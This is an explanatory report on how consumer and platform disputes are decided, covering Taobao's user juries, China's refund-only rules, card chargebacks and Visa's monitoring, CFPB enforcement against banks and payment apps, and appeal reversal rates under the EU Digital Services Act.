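Taobao, Alibaba's large Chinese marketplace, asked juries of its users to decide disputes. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, says the company did this because it had roughly 400 employees to handle complaints, and its platforms handled more than 12.7 billion transactions in a year. The juries began in 2012 with merchants' objections to penalties from Taobao, and in June 2013 the company extended them to buyers' complaints against merchants.

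*Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms* (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024) covers 618,329 Taobao disputes from June 2016 to February 2018. If a seller refused a refund, the buyer could take the case to Taobao's staff or to a jury. Jurors were volunteers who had been registered for at least a year, had a good credit record and had passed a test. The software sent them random batches of cases with the parties' names removed. They voted separately and earned the same number of points whichever way they voted. The first side to reach 16 votes won, except between August 2017 and January 2018, when 7 votes were enough. If the buyer won, Taobao took the money from the disputed payment or the seller's deposit.

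Under the 7-vote rule, juries took a median of 73 minutes to decide a case, while Taobao's staff normally needed three or four business days. But about 80% of the jurors were buyers, and sellers complained that buyers would side with each other.

To test whether jurors favored their own side, Kwan and colleagues compared how buyers and sellers voted in the same case, so that differences between cases could not distort the result. Sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller, a relative increase of about 10%, since only about 40% of all votes went to sellers. The gap was about a third larger in close cases. It also grew when jurors learned that the majority had ruled against their own side more often than they had themselves.

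Experience, by contrast, narrowed the gap. It was about 23 points among jurors with no experience, but just over 1 point at the experience level of the juror who cast the median vote, who had handled more than 10,000 cases. Experienced jurors had a large influence because the most active 10% of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes.

A biased vote changes the result only if the case is close. In a simulation based on the real voting patterns, bias changed at most about 2% of outcomes under the 7-vote rule. That figure assumes all of the bias was on the buyers' side, and the share was 0.3% if all of it was on the sellers' side.

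Kwan and colleagues then used the simulation to test remedies. Raising the threshold from 7 votes to 16 reduced the number of affected outcomes by only 5% to 17%, because the extra votes came from less experienced jurors. Recruiting twice as many new jurors made the problem worse. The most effective remedy was to check the first five votes and, if they split three to two, show the case only to experienced jurors from then on. This cut the number of affected outcomes by 41% to 71%, again depending on whose bias it was. Taobao did not test this policy on real cases.

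The study measures one kind of bias, not whether each case was decided correctly. A forged photograph that fools buyers and sellers equally, for example, wouldn't affect these figures. Appeals wouldn't reveal the error either. A losing party could ask Taobao's employees to re-examine the case, according to Sixth Tone, but the data for more than 600,000 cases contain fewer than 100 appeals. Taobao's jurors may have been very good, or the losers may have thought an appeal was pointless.

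### China's refund-only rules

In 2021, the Chinese marketplace Pinduoduo introduced a "refund-only" policy, which let buyers get their money back and keep the goods. This made sense for fresh food, which can't be resold after a return, and for goods that cost less than the postage. But the policy spread to all kinds of products and became an industry norm by 2023, according to TechNode's *China’s e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025). The South China Morning Post's *New refund policies from Alibaba’s Taobao and JD.com spark fears* (2024) reported that Taobao and JD.com adopted versions of it in late December 2023.

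Platforms could grant these refunds without the merchant's approval (Fan, 2025, *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules*). In KrASIA's *China’s e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds*, a woman who sold make-up samples says that when buyers wrote "bad quality", Pinduoduo would immediately refund them. Several merchants said that Pinduoduo also monitored their chats with buyers in real time, and refunded the buyer on the spot if it judged that the merchant was not replying politely.

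The make-up seller estimated that refund-only requests on Pinduoduo amounted to about 5% of her sales the year before. She received fewer on Taobao, where she sold the same products. Her appeals took seven to ten days each and mostly failed. A research firm, 100 EC, surveyed more than 2,000 sellers on several platforms and found that only 1% had received no refund-only requests in the past year. Another 8% said they had been forced to refund about 80% of their orders without a return. A shop probably couldn't survive that, so some of these sellers may have misunderstood the question or exaggerated.

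The policy appealed to platforms because sellers paid for wrongful refunds. Suppose a platform expects to lose 50 yuan of future business whenever it refuses an honest buyer. If it also had to pay 50 yuan for each wrongful refund, it should approve only claims that are more likely honest than not. If the seller pays instead, and a wrongful refund costs the platform 1 yuan in complaints, it should approve any claim with more than about a 2% chance of being honest, which leaves little reason to examine the evidence.

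Lowering the threshold can also attract more dishonest claims. If 50 of every 1,000 claims are dishonest and the platform pays them all, 5% of its refunds are wrong. Once people learn that it pays everyone, dishonest claims might rise to 300 while honest claims stay at 950, making 24% of refunds wrong under the same rule. Something like this happened in China, where groups on social media charged between $4 and $40 to teach people how to get refunds. Caixin's *E-Commerce Platforms’ Buyer-Friendly Policies Leave Door Open for Scammers* (2024) described sellers as mostly powerless against such schemes. Few sellers took buyers to court. Chinese courts handled around 500 disputes over these refunds between 2021 and July 2024, nearly half of them in 2023.

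Taobao changed its policy in August 2024, giving highly rated shops more room to negotiate with buyers and using a model to identify "abnormal consumers", such as those who made an excessive number of claims. A few months later, according to KrASIA, Taobao said it was blocking more than 400,000 unreasonable refunds a day and had paid over 300 million yuan (about $42 million) to merchants who had appealed successfully.

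Taobao's figures fit two explanations. Most of the blocked claims may have been false, in which case the company had presumably been granting very large numbers of such refunds before August, or the new model may have been too strict and refused honest buyers in similar numbers. The 300 million yuan does suggest that merchants' appeals exposed real errors, but their success rate can't be calculated without the number of appeals.

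China's market regulator and commerce ministry told PDD, Pinduoduo's owner, to fix its refund-only practice, according to Chen's *Why Beijing has put e-commerce sector’s ‘refund-only’ policy and PDD under scrutiny*. Caixin's *E-Commerce Giants’ Refund U-Turn* (2025) reported that in April 2025, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou all proposed changes and promised not to intervene unnecessarily between merchants and buyers. Merchants would handle refund requests for goods that had already arrived. IADS's *Chinese e-commerce platforms to end refund-without-returns amid weak economy* (2025) gives July 2025 as the official deadline and mentions protests by merchants at an office of Temu, PDD's overseas marketplace.

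Since 1 February 2026, national rules have barred platforms from using their own rules to force merchants to bear after-sales responsibilities, according to Mok (2026), in *Measures for the Oversight of the Rules of Online Trading Platforms*. A newspaper commentary by 俞 (2026), *别让“仅退款”规则善意变成免费提货通道* (roughly, "Don't let well-meant refund-only rules become a way to get goods for free"), quotes the relevant article, which names refunds without return and covers disguised pressure. In July, five platforms introduced graded procedures for refund-only claims. In August, Pinduoduo gave merchants 36 hours to negotiate with the buyer, and Douyin can turn a refund-only request into an ordinary return with free postage, according to *香菜退完退冰柜？*, an opinion column from DoNews.

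Merchants have noticed less change than these rules suggest. In *仅退款”换马甲？* ("Is Refund-Only Just Under a New Name?"), China National Radio reporters 路 and 隋 (2026) found that several platforms now call refund-only "advance refund" or "refund without return". The platform still pays the buyer first and leaves the merchant to recover the goods. One fruit seller said refund-only claims still made up 3% to 4% of his monthly transactions, about the same as before the new rules. Chen Yinjiang, a consumer-law specialist, said that a platform that pays without a strict check and then leaves the merchant to pursue the buyer is still forcing the merchant to bear the cost.

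### Forged photographs

The fruit seller, a Mr Cheng, had his own dispute in late April 2026, when a customer claimed that a durian costing 190.71 yuan had arrived mouldy. The customer sent a photograph of Cheng's durian, firm on one side and black with mould on the other. Cheng found this odd because the fruit had been refrigerated in transit and had arrived the next day. His shop asked for one continuous video of both sides, but the buyer refused.

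The platform approved the refund at about 10:50 in the morning. Cheng appealed with a video of the fruit being packed, the delivery records and a comparison of the fruit's condition, but he had lost the appeal by about 11:30. He then travelled twice to the neighbouring province where the buyer lived, hired a lawyer, found his packaging in a bin outside her house and went to the police. The buyer eventually admitted that she had forged the photograph, and the police detained her for seven days. The platform returned his 190.71 yuan only after this. The buyer's father paid Cheng 1,000 yuan in compensation, which Cheng gave away. The dispute had cost him more than 5,000 yuan.

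The radio report doesn't say whether the buyer used AI to make the picture. Staff told Cheng that the platform had believed the buyer because her account was new and had no record of malicious refund claims, so the picture would not have needed to be very good. The platform advertises a double check by software and people, but Cheng saw no sign of one. He had noticed what was wrong with the picture by asking whether a durian could go mouldy like that overnight, and anyone who knew the delivery time could have done the same.

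Generative AI makes it much easier to fake a photograph of a mouldy durian or a cracked table, and marketplaces have started to respond with AI of their own. In July 2026 Taobao and its sister site Tmall introduced a model that lets merchants check photographs for signs of forgery with one click, according to 俞. How much it helps depends on what the platform does with the result. If 1% of photographs are forged, a detector that catches 90% of the forgeries but also flags 2% of the genuine pictures will flag about two honest buyers for each forger it catches. A platform would do better to ask for a video, as Cheng's shop did, than to refuse every flagged claim, although AI can increasingly fake videos too.

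Some false claims don't need a forged picture. The merchant Liu Feng sold a Bluetooth speaker and got back a parcel of cotton swabs. The collection point's system marked the return as received, which triggered an instant refund. The delivery record was accurate, but it showed only that a parcel had arrived. Liu had not filmed himself opening the parcel, so he couldn't prove what was in it and had no way to appeal. In another case, a buyer got an advance refund on two freezers worth 4,070 yuan and said they had been destroyed. The merchant travelled to the buyer's premises and found a freezer plugged in and running.

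A buyer's history can expose fraud that no single claim would. In Xi'an, a 29-year-old woman placed more than 400 orders with the grocery platform Hema over three years and got refunds on nearly all of them. Each order came to only about 40 yuan, but the total was over 17,000 yuan. Hema discovered the pattern only when it checked its internal data, and the police detained her on suspicion of fraud. An eBay employee had caught the BlackBerry buyer the same way, by looking at the other open cases. But a clean history proves little if anyone can open a new account, and the durian buyer's account was new.

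## Card chargebacks and bank dispute decisions

A buyer who loses a marketplace claim can often dispute the charge with the bank that issued their card. The bank hasn't seen the goods either, and only the buyer is its customer. Boehmer (2026) argues that banks have an incentive to keep cardholders happy and that this can influence their decisions. Boehmer works for Justt, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants.

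Visa's 106 million disputes in 2025 are only part of the total. The research firm Datos Insights expects about 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026, worth $36.9 billion, and 359 million in 2029, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025). Mastercard sells tools for preventing disputes, so it benefits if merchants expect more of them.

### One payment from dispute to arbitration

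Suppose a US cardholder sees a $110 charge on her statement and doesn't recognise the online shop's name. US law generally gives her 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report an error. Her banking app may first show her the shop's logo and a receipt, which sometimes remind her of the purchase. If she still disputes the payment, the bank assigns a reason code based on what she says went wrong: fraud, a problem with the goods or service, or a processing error. The shop needs different evidence for each. A delivery record rebuts a claim that nothing arrived, but it doesn't prove that the cardholder placed the order.

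Many banks let customers file a dispute in the app without talking to anyone. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025), also based on Datos research, reports that US banks that did this received 30% to 40% more disputes. Some of the extra disputes are presumably valid and would not have been filed if customers had to wait on the phone.

The bank's deadline for resolving a dispute depends on the kind of card. For credit cards, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, sets out the rules in *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024). The bank must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until the dispute is resolved, the bank may not report the cardholder as delinquent for leaving the disputed amount unpaid.

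When a cardholder disputes a debit card transaction, the money has already left the account, so the bank has only 10 business days to investigate. If the bank returns the money in the meantime, a step called provisional credit, it can take up to 45 days, or up to 90 days for a purchase. The bank can reverse the credit if it rejects the claim.

These deadlines cover what the bank owes its customer. The card network's rules determine whether the bank can recover the money from the shop. If the amount is small, the bank may not try; the banks in the Datos study wrote off $17.90 on average. Otherwise it files a chargeback, though for fraud claims Visa's software checks the payment records first. The shop can also automate its side with a Visa tool that accepts every dispute meeting criteria the shop has chosen. If the shop chose to accept all claims below $20, for example, nobody would check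 whether they were true.

If the shop contests the chargeback (representment), it has to send its evidence by a deadline that the card network and the shop's payment company set. The payment company may reject the evidence. If it doesn't, the cardholder's bank, which brought the claim, also judges the shop's reply.

If the bank sides with the shop, the woman can ask the bank to look again. This can lead to a second chargeback, known as pre-arbitration, and the shop must supply new evidence. If the two sides still disagree, the network makes a binding decision from the existing case file, and the loser pays a fee of about $500 to $600 in the US. With a $550 fee, the shop can expect to gain from taking a $110 case to arbitration only if its chance of winning is above 83%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is about 35%.

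Mastercard's 2025 report includes a breakdown of how US disputes end. Out of every 1,000:

| Outcome | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The cardholder recognised the payment, or the merchant refunded it | 83 |
| The bank wrote off the amount | 181 |
| The merchant did not contest the chargeback | 337 |
| The merchant contested it and the bank won | 299 |
| The merchant contested it and won | 81 |
| The case went to pre-arbitration or arbitration | 19 |

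In 518 of these cases, the merchant submitted no evidence and the cardholder kept the money. At most 19 reached the card network, the only decision-maker that represents neither side.

### Win rates

Merchants won 81 of the 399 chargebacks they contested in this breakdown, or 20%. If they had also won all 19 of the cases that went further, the rate would have been 25%, still below the 54% that US merchants in the same report said they won.

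The breakdown seems to reflect the banks' view, since the 23 banks that Datos interviewed claimed to win about 75% of contested chargebacks. The 54% comes from a survey of midsize and large merchants, which probably prepare better evidence than small shops do. One or both sides may also overestimate their success.

Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026) quotes two more rates from Chargebacks911, which, like Redo, sells chargeback services. Merchants said they won 44.6% of the disputes they fought but recovered 10.7% of the money at stake in all their chargebacks. Only the second rate includes chargebacks the merchants didn't fight, and it also counts a win as a loss if the bank later overturned it.

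A merchant can raise its win rate by contesting only the chargebacks for which it has the strongest evidence. Suppose a shop receives 100 chargebacks of equal value, contests the 20 with the best evidence and wins 12. Its win rate is 60%, and it recovers 12% of the money. If it also contests 30 weaker cases and wins six of them, its win rate falls to 36%, but it recovers 18% of the money.

Redo blames the low recovery rate mostly on merchants missing deadlines, a problem its own product is meant to solve. But some of the uncontested claims were surely valid, and others weren't worth contesting. A merchant with a 45% chance of recovering $110 can expect to get back about $50, while Mastercard puts merchants' average internal costs at $82 per chargeback. Merchants may therefore pay many false claims because disproving them would cost more, and neither rate measures how often this happens.

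### Estimates of first-party misuse

Merchants complain most about first-party misuse, in which a cardholder disputes a valid payment. Redo quotes Visa's estimate that this accounts for about 20% of fraud disputes, or up to 30% for large online merchants. It also quotes Juniper Research's estimate of 22% of all chargebacks in 2026. In Mastercard's 2025 report, banks put the share at 13% of all disputes and merchants at 21% of their chargebacks.

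Some of the disagreement disappears when all the figures are expressed as shares of fraud disputes. The banks classed 72% of disputes as some kind of fraud, so their 13% of all disputes is 18% of fraud disputes, close to Visa's estimate. The merchants classed only 45% as fraud, so their 21% is almost half of fraud disputes. The remaining disagreement is over whom to believe when a cardholder denies making a payment. Some banks do not record whether the cardholder or a stranger was responsible, and Mastercard suggests that some may label every dispute as fraud if they have no better category.

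The estimates also differ in how they treat honest mistakes. Mastercard reports that 48% of consumers have mistakenly disputed a legitimate charge. Its article on costs defines first-party fraud as *knowingly* disputing a valid purchase, but the definition in its 2025 report could also include a confused customer. The merchant loses the same amount whether the dispute is dishonest or mistaken, but a clearer merchant name on the statement would prevent only the mistakes.

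The highest estimates of what merchants lose to disputes over legitimate charges are hard to believe. Boehmer cites industry studies suggesting that these disputes cost merchants more than $100 billion a year, nearly three times the total value Datos expects for chargebacks worldwide in 2026. If the estimate is right, it must include very large indirect costs.

### Visa's monitoring programme

A dispute can hurt a merchant even if the merchant wins it. Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for payments made without the card present, such as online purchases:

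VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

On 1 April 2026, the threshold for an "excessive" merchant fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region. To count as excessive there, a merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month, so most small shops are exempt. The merchant's bank faces stricter limits of 0.5% and 0.7% across all its merchants, so it has reason to worry well before a merchant reaches 1.5%.

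Disputes that a merchant wins still count toward Visa's ratio. The only exclusions Visa lists are disputes that the merchant settles through a pre-dispute tool and fraud reports that the merchant answers with a record of the same customer's earlier, undisputed orders. Redo also reads the rule as counting disputes the merchant wins. Because the formula adds fraud reports to disputes, a single payment on a stolen card can apparently count twice. Boehmer notes that refunding a customer after an early alert prevents the dispute but leaves the fraud report in the ratio.

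Suppose an online shop has 100,000 settled payments, 900 fraud reports and 700 disputes in a month. Its ratio of fraud reports and disputes to payments is 1.6%. If it fights all 700 disputes and wins half of them, the ratio is still 1.6%. If it instead prevents 200 of the disputes by refunding the customers before they file, the ratio falls to 1.4%.

The fee for a merchant over the limit is $8 per dispute or fraud report, according to the payment processor Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. Once Visa had placed this shop in the programme, a month at 1.6% would cost it $12,800. A merchant that stays over the limit may also lose the ability to take cards and be put on an industry blacklist. The shop therefore has good reason to refund some customers it believes are lying.

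### Visa's AI tools

The tools that Visa announced in April 2026 serve both sides of a dispute. One drafts merchants' responses and predicts how likely the merchant is to win. Another, Dispute Intelligence, uses predictive models and Visa's worldwide data on payments and disputes to give bank staff guidance on individual cases. A third summarises evidence for cardholders' banks and fills in questionnaires for merchants' banks. Visa made Dispute Intelligence available immediately, but the merchants' tool was still in a pilot that Visa planned to expand in late 2026.

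If these tools become common, merchants will use one Visa model to predict whether a bank will accept their evidence, and the bank will use another for advice on the case. Visa will make the final ruling if the two sides can't agree. The predictions would probably raise merchants' win rates, because merchants would drop cases with low scores, but this wouldn't make any decision more accurate. A merchant with a valid but unusual case might get a low score and give up, so nobody would learn that the score was wrong. Visa's announcement includes no error rates for the tools.

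### Bank of America's fraud filter

Banks can also reject valid claims from their own customers. During the pandemic, Bank of America provided prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. In the summer of 2020, reports that someone else had taken money from these cards surged. At first, the bank's investigators could compare the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, check footage from the bank's cash machines or contact the cardholder. On 28 September 2020, the bank introduced an automated "fraud filter" with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank ruled that no error had occurred and normally froze the account, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022).

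The filter therefore made both kinds of error, rejecting valid claims and penalising people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their benefits for weeks or months, and the bank would not accept new benefit payments into the account. Some people faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud required a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

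The filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims. The CFPB's order doesn't give the total number of rejections, so the filter's precision is unknown, and some of the other rejected claims were presumably fraudulent. The bank also ran the filter on old cases and took back the money from more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the cardholder asked.

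Getting an account unfrozen was very difficult in California. Until March 2021, the bank generally told cardholders to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which had answered and resolved only 1% of calls in August 2020. The bank had not warned the agency before freezing accounts. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. From 18 March 2021, it blocked cards instead of freezing accounts and let people verify their identity with the bank directly, but it kept using the filter to reject claims until June.

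### The missing Apple Card disputes

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the Wallet app button that customers used to report a problem, and Goldman investigated the disputes. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready" for technical reasons. The companies' contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused.

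Apple failed to forward tens of thousands of disputes to Goldman, according to CU Times' *CFPB Ends Apple Card Consent Order After $25 Million Penalty* (2025), so a customer could report a problem in the app without the bank ever seeing it. Reversal rates would not include these cases, because the bank never decided them.

Goldman mishandled many disputes that did reach it. In about 167,000 cases, the bank sent the required acknowledgement or final answer late or not at all. The CFPB blamed mistakes in Goldman's technology, procedures and staff work. Goldman also held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use without reasonably investigating, and it wrongly sent hundreds of negative reports to credit bureaus.

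The CFPB ordered Goldman to notify customers whose disputes it had received before 22 September 2021 and not credited that its decision might be wrong, unless it had already reinvestigated the case. Those customers then had 120 days to ask for another review. The order also requires the bank to credit the full disputed amount whenever it fails to acknowledge a billing dispute on time, which makes ignoring disputes expensive. As with the default decisions of Europe's out-of-court dispute bodies, the customer then wins without anyone establishing whether the claim was valid.

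### Cash App's chargebacks

Block, which runs the payment app Cash App, answered many reports of stolen money with automatic template messages. One asked for details that the law doesn't require before an investigation, such as whether the customer had contacted the merchant. If the customer didn't provide them, Block left the investigation unfinished or never started it. Another told customers that the company could do nothing more, and Block used it to close cases that nobody had dealt with. Until February 2021, Cash App had no live telephone support, and thieves posted fake support numbers online to take over the accounts of people looking for help.

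Block also told customers to ask their banks for a chargeback if an unauthorised payment had come from a linked bank account, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Block, Inc.* (2025). But from 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of chargebacks on payments between individuals without checking whether the customer had authorised the payment. If the bank resubmitted the chargeback, Block nearly always accepted it.

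Between 2019 and 2022, Block avoided paying 25% to 36% of chargebacks each year, a share it called its "win rate". Most of these wins must have come from banks that decided a second attempt wasn't worth the cost, so the win rate is almost no evidence of whether the payments were genuine.

Block sometimes rejected claims based on a single fact. For example, it refused refunds because a payment came from a device regularly used with the account, although a payment made by a thief with the customer's unlocked phone would also come from that device. It also failed to give provisional credit for at least 153,866 claims about its Cash Card that took longer than 10 business days to investigate.

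### Redress and the status of the orders

Bank of America, Goldman and Block settled without admitting or denying the CFPB's findings. Apple said that it strongly disagreed with the bureau's account of its conduct, Banking Dive reported. The figures below come from the CFPB's case pages, *Bank of America, N.A.*, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, *Apple Inc.* and *Block, Inc.*

| Company | Redress for customers | Penalties | Status of the CFPB's order |
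|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Refunds and compensation for the harm; no fixed total | $225 million | No termination listed as of June 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | $19.8 million | $45 million | No termination listed as of July 2026 |
| Apple | None listed | $25 million | Terminated in September 2025 |
| Block | $75 million to $120 million | $55 million | No termination listed as of August 2026 |

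The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also fined Bank of America $125 million. The CFPB put the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars, and customers with evidence of larger losses could claim more than the standard compensation. The bureau also barred the bank from rejecting claims or freezing accounts on these cards solely because of an automated filter. That order runs until at least July 2027 unless the bureau ends it early.

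*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its own order against Bank of America in June 2026. The OCC ends an order when a bank has complied, but also when the unmet requirements are out of date or have moved into a new order (OCC, 2026), so the termination alone doesn't show that the bank fixed everything.

The CFPB ended its order against Apple less than one year into a planned five years of monitoring, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* reported. The agency also waived any alleged failure to comply. On the same day, it ended an order against U.S. Bank. According to the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association*, the bank had been slow to investigate claims from its prepaid cardholders and had to pay them $5.7 million.

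### A seller's complaint to the UK ombudsman

In the UK, a private seller who loses a chargeback may be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that rules on complaints against financial companies. *DRN-5008833*, one of its decisions, concerns a mobile phone that Mr S sold on eBay in June 2022. In late July, the buyer asked to return the phone, saying they had ordered it by accident. Mr S refused, as eBay's rules allowed. About a week later, the buyer started a chargeback, now claiming that the phone was not as described.

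Mr S sent a photograph of the phone to eBay Commerce, eBay's payment company, whose system allowed him to upload only one picture. The company forwarded it to the buyer's bank in August. In October the bank ruled for the buyer, and eBay Commerce took the money back from Mr S.

The ombudsman, James Staples, could not find out why the bank had decided this way. He saw no sign that eBay Commerce had told the bank that the buyer still had the phone and had earlier given a different reason for wanting a refund. He accepted that this information might not have changed the result.

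Staples ruled for Mr S in late 2024, mainly because eBay Commerce's terms had not made clear that a private seller could lose both the goods and the money. The company objected that it had no control over the bank's decision. Staples ordered eBay Commerce to repay Mr S with 8% annual interest but did not overturn the chargeback, so eBay Commerce bore the loss and the buyer kept both the phone and the refund.

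## Appeals against removed posts, videos and listings

A user who contests a removal has only the platform's notice and an appeal form, which goes back to the company that removed the post. No outside party passes on the user's evidence, as a shop's bank does in a chargeback dispute.

### What the DSA requires of an appeal

An appeal starts with the statement of reasons that Article 17 of the DSA requires. As Papaevangelou and Votta note, the statement must name the measure taken, since a platform can also hide a post from search, show it to fewer people or stop paying its author. Article 17 makes an exception for spam, or "deceptive high-volume commercial content". If software mistakes a small shop's genuine advert for spam, the shop may never get a statement of reasons to contest.

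Article 20 lets users contest any of these measures. It also lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, but few do. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), they filed about 1% of the 490,000 complaints over YouTube content in the first half of 2025. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received 153 such appeals in the second half of the year. Of these, 144 didn't contest an earlier decision, and only one succeeded. Complaint figures are therefore of very little use for estimating false negatives, meaning posts that platforms wrongly left up.

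The article also requires an appeal system that is easy to use and lets people back up their complaints. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram fell short because users could not explain their case or add supporting evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints and that Meta denies breaking the law. Under such a system, the knife restorer in Lyon couldn't tell the reviewer that he repairs knives and sells none. The reviewer would see the same video the software assessed, with no new information.

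Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone, but it doesn't say how long a person must spend on each one. According to figures from Social Media Today, TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and had about 3,700 moderators for the EU. If those moderators decided every complaint, each handled about 33 per working day on top of their other reviews. That is feasible if most cases take a few minutes.

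Apple has people approve even the first decision. In the first half of 2026, it took 11.8 million measures against apps, accounts and other material on its App Store in the EU, with 687 moderators. That is roughly 17,000 measures per moderator, or about 135 per working day, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Software had flagged 63% of the cases. Moderators may approve many similar cases at once, but if they don't, they have less than four minutes for each. Apple gives no error rates for its software because, it says, people make the decisions.

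### Outcomes in the second half of 2025

The European Commission's overall reversal rate of 30% covers about two years and many services. The reports for the second half of 2025 are easier to compare because they use a common template. Before that, file formats and categories differed from service to service, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Maynard compiled the results from the largest platforms, which reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The table combines Facebook and Instagram.

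| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15,305,304 | 36% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

TikTok, Facebook and Instagram received about two-thirds of the complaints with known outcomes, so the 39.1% mostly describes them.

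Google Search received more complaints than any other service but published no outcomes, probably because the DSA requires online platforms to report how they decided complaints and classes Google Search as a search engine. The total reversal rate would be 28% if Google had rejected all 17.8 million complaints and 56% if it had granted them all.

### Why marketplaces reverse so many decisions

The three shopping services have the highest rates in the table, but this doesn't show that their software is the worst, because sellers can often fix what was wrong with a listing. If a marketplace blocks a toy because the seller hasn't supplied a safety certificate, and restores it once the seller sends one, both decisions are correct, yet this can count as a reversal. Google states that it may reverse a decision after receiving additional information from the person appealing or after taking a second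 look at the content.

Marketplaces also have a financial reason to grant appeals, since they can earn money from a restored listing, while a social network gains very little from restoring one video. Neither explanation rules out bad software as a cause, and the published figures don't show how many of SHEIN's reversals corrected a mistake.

The share of decisions that sellers contest also matters. In the first half of 2025, merchants and other users in the EU appealed less than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated actions. Google overturned most of the decisions they appealed, but these reversals made up less than 0.05% of all the actions. Google Shopping received about 1.8 million complaints about actions it had taken, which implies that it took at least 2.5 billion actions.

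It is very unlikely that merchants who didn't appeal were wronged as often as those who did, since Google would then have made well over a billion wrong decisions in six months. A merchant has little reason to contest the rejection of a product that Google clearly doesn't accept, and one with thousands of listings may find it easier to correct the product data than to appeal. Some wronged merchants surely didn't appeal either, so the true error rate is probably higher than 0.05%, though these figures don't show by how much.

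Reversal rates differ widely even within one company. The rates below are for the first half of 2025 and leave out complaints that ended without a decision, such as those the user withdrew.

| Google service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 1,815,914 | 73% |
| Google Maps, users' contributions | 2,116,136 | 61% |
| YouTube, creators' content | 441,121 | 56% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 1,712,558 | 36% |
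| Google Play, apps and reviews | 24,692 | 29% |

Some removals on Google Maps begin with a complaint from outside Google. Google received 930,825 notices alleging defamation on Maps, presumably most of them from businesses that disliked a review. Notices of all kinds led to about 934,000 actions on Maps, almost one per notice, and software alone processed two-thirds of the notices. A customer whose honest review is removed may have to appeal to get it restored.

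Maps is also one of the few services with a random sample to compare with the appeals. Human reviewers checked a sample of all users' contributions and agreed with the software 88% of the time (margin of error 81% to 92%). The software was therefore wrong about 12% of the time, counting both kinds of error, even though 61% of complaints succeeded.

The sample also shows differences between languages that might not be visible in appeals. Accuracy was 94% for Greek and Norwegian but 76% for Irish and 72% for Maltese. Google listed no moderators who had reviewed Maps content in Irish, Maltese or Estonian. Accuracy for Estonian was still 87%, so the lack of moderators can't be the whole explanation.

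### YouTube's sudden drop

YouTube's 9.6% appears to combine complaints about creators' content and about advertisements. Calculated the same way, its reversal rate in the first half of 2025 was 40%. Reversals fell only from about 870,000 to about 670,000, but failed complaints rose from 1.3 million to 6.3 million.

YouTube probably received many more hopeless complaints or changed how it counted complaints when the new template came in. It could hardly have become so much more accurate within a few months. If creators filed and won as many complaints as in the first half, only about 6% of the remaining complaints succeeded.

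Even among creators, who won 56% of their appeals, Google says that most reversals lifted limits on a video's advertising rather than restoring a removed video. It calls this "an expected outcome" of a system that encourages creators to ask for a second look. Such a limit may cost a creator a few days' income, but viewers can still watch the video. Comparing YouTube with TikTok therefore mostly means comparing advertisers with people who post videos.

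At Automattic, a much smaller service, the approval rate for users' appeals depends on whether duplicates are counted. With duplicates included, the rate was 43% in the first half of 2025 and 42% in the second half. Duplicates fell from 19% of appeals to 10% between the two periods, and without them the approval rate fell from 52% to 47%.

### How many users appeal

Most people don't contest a removal. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received about 6 complaints for every 100 actions it took on its own initiative to enforce its terms, based on action counts from Trujillo and colleagues. Facebook and Instagram together received about 7, YouTube about 9 including advertisements, and Snapchat less than 1. These ratios are approximate because some complaints concern older decisions or rejected reports.

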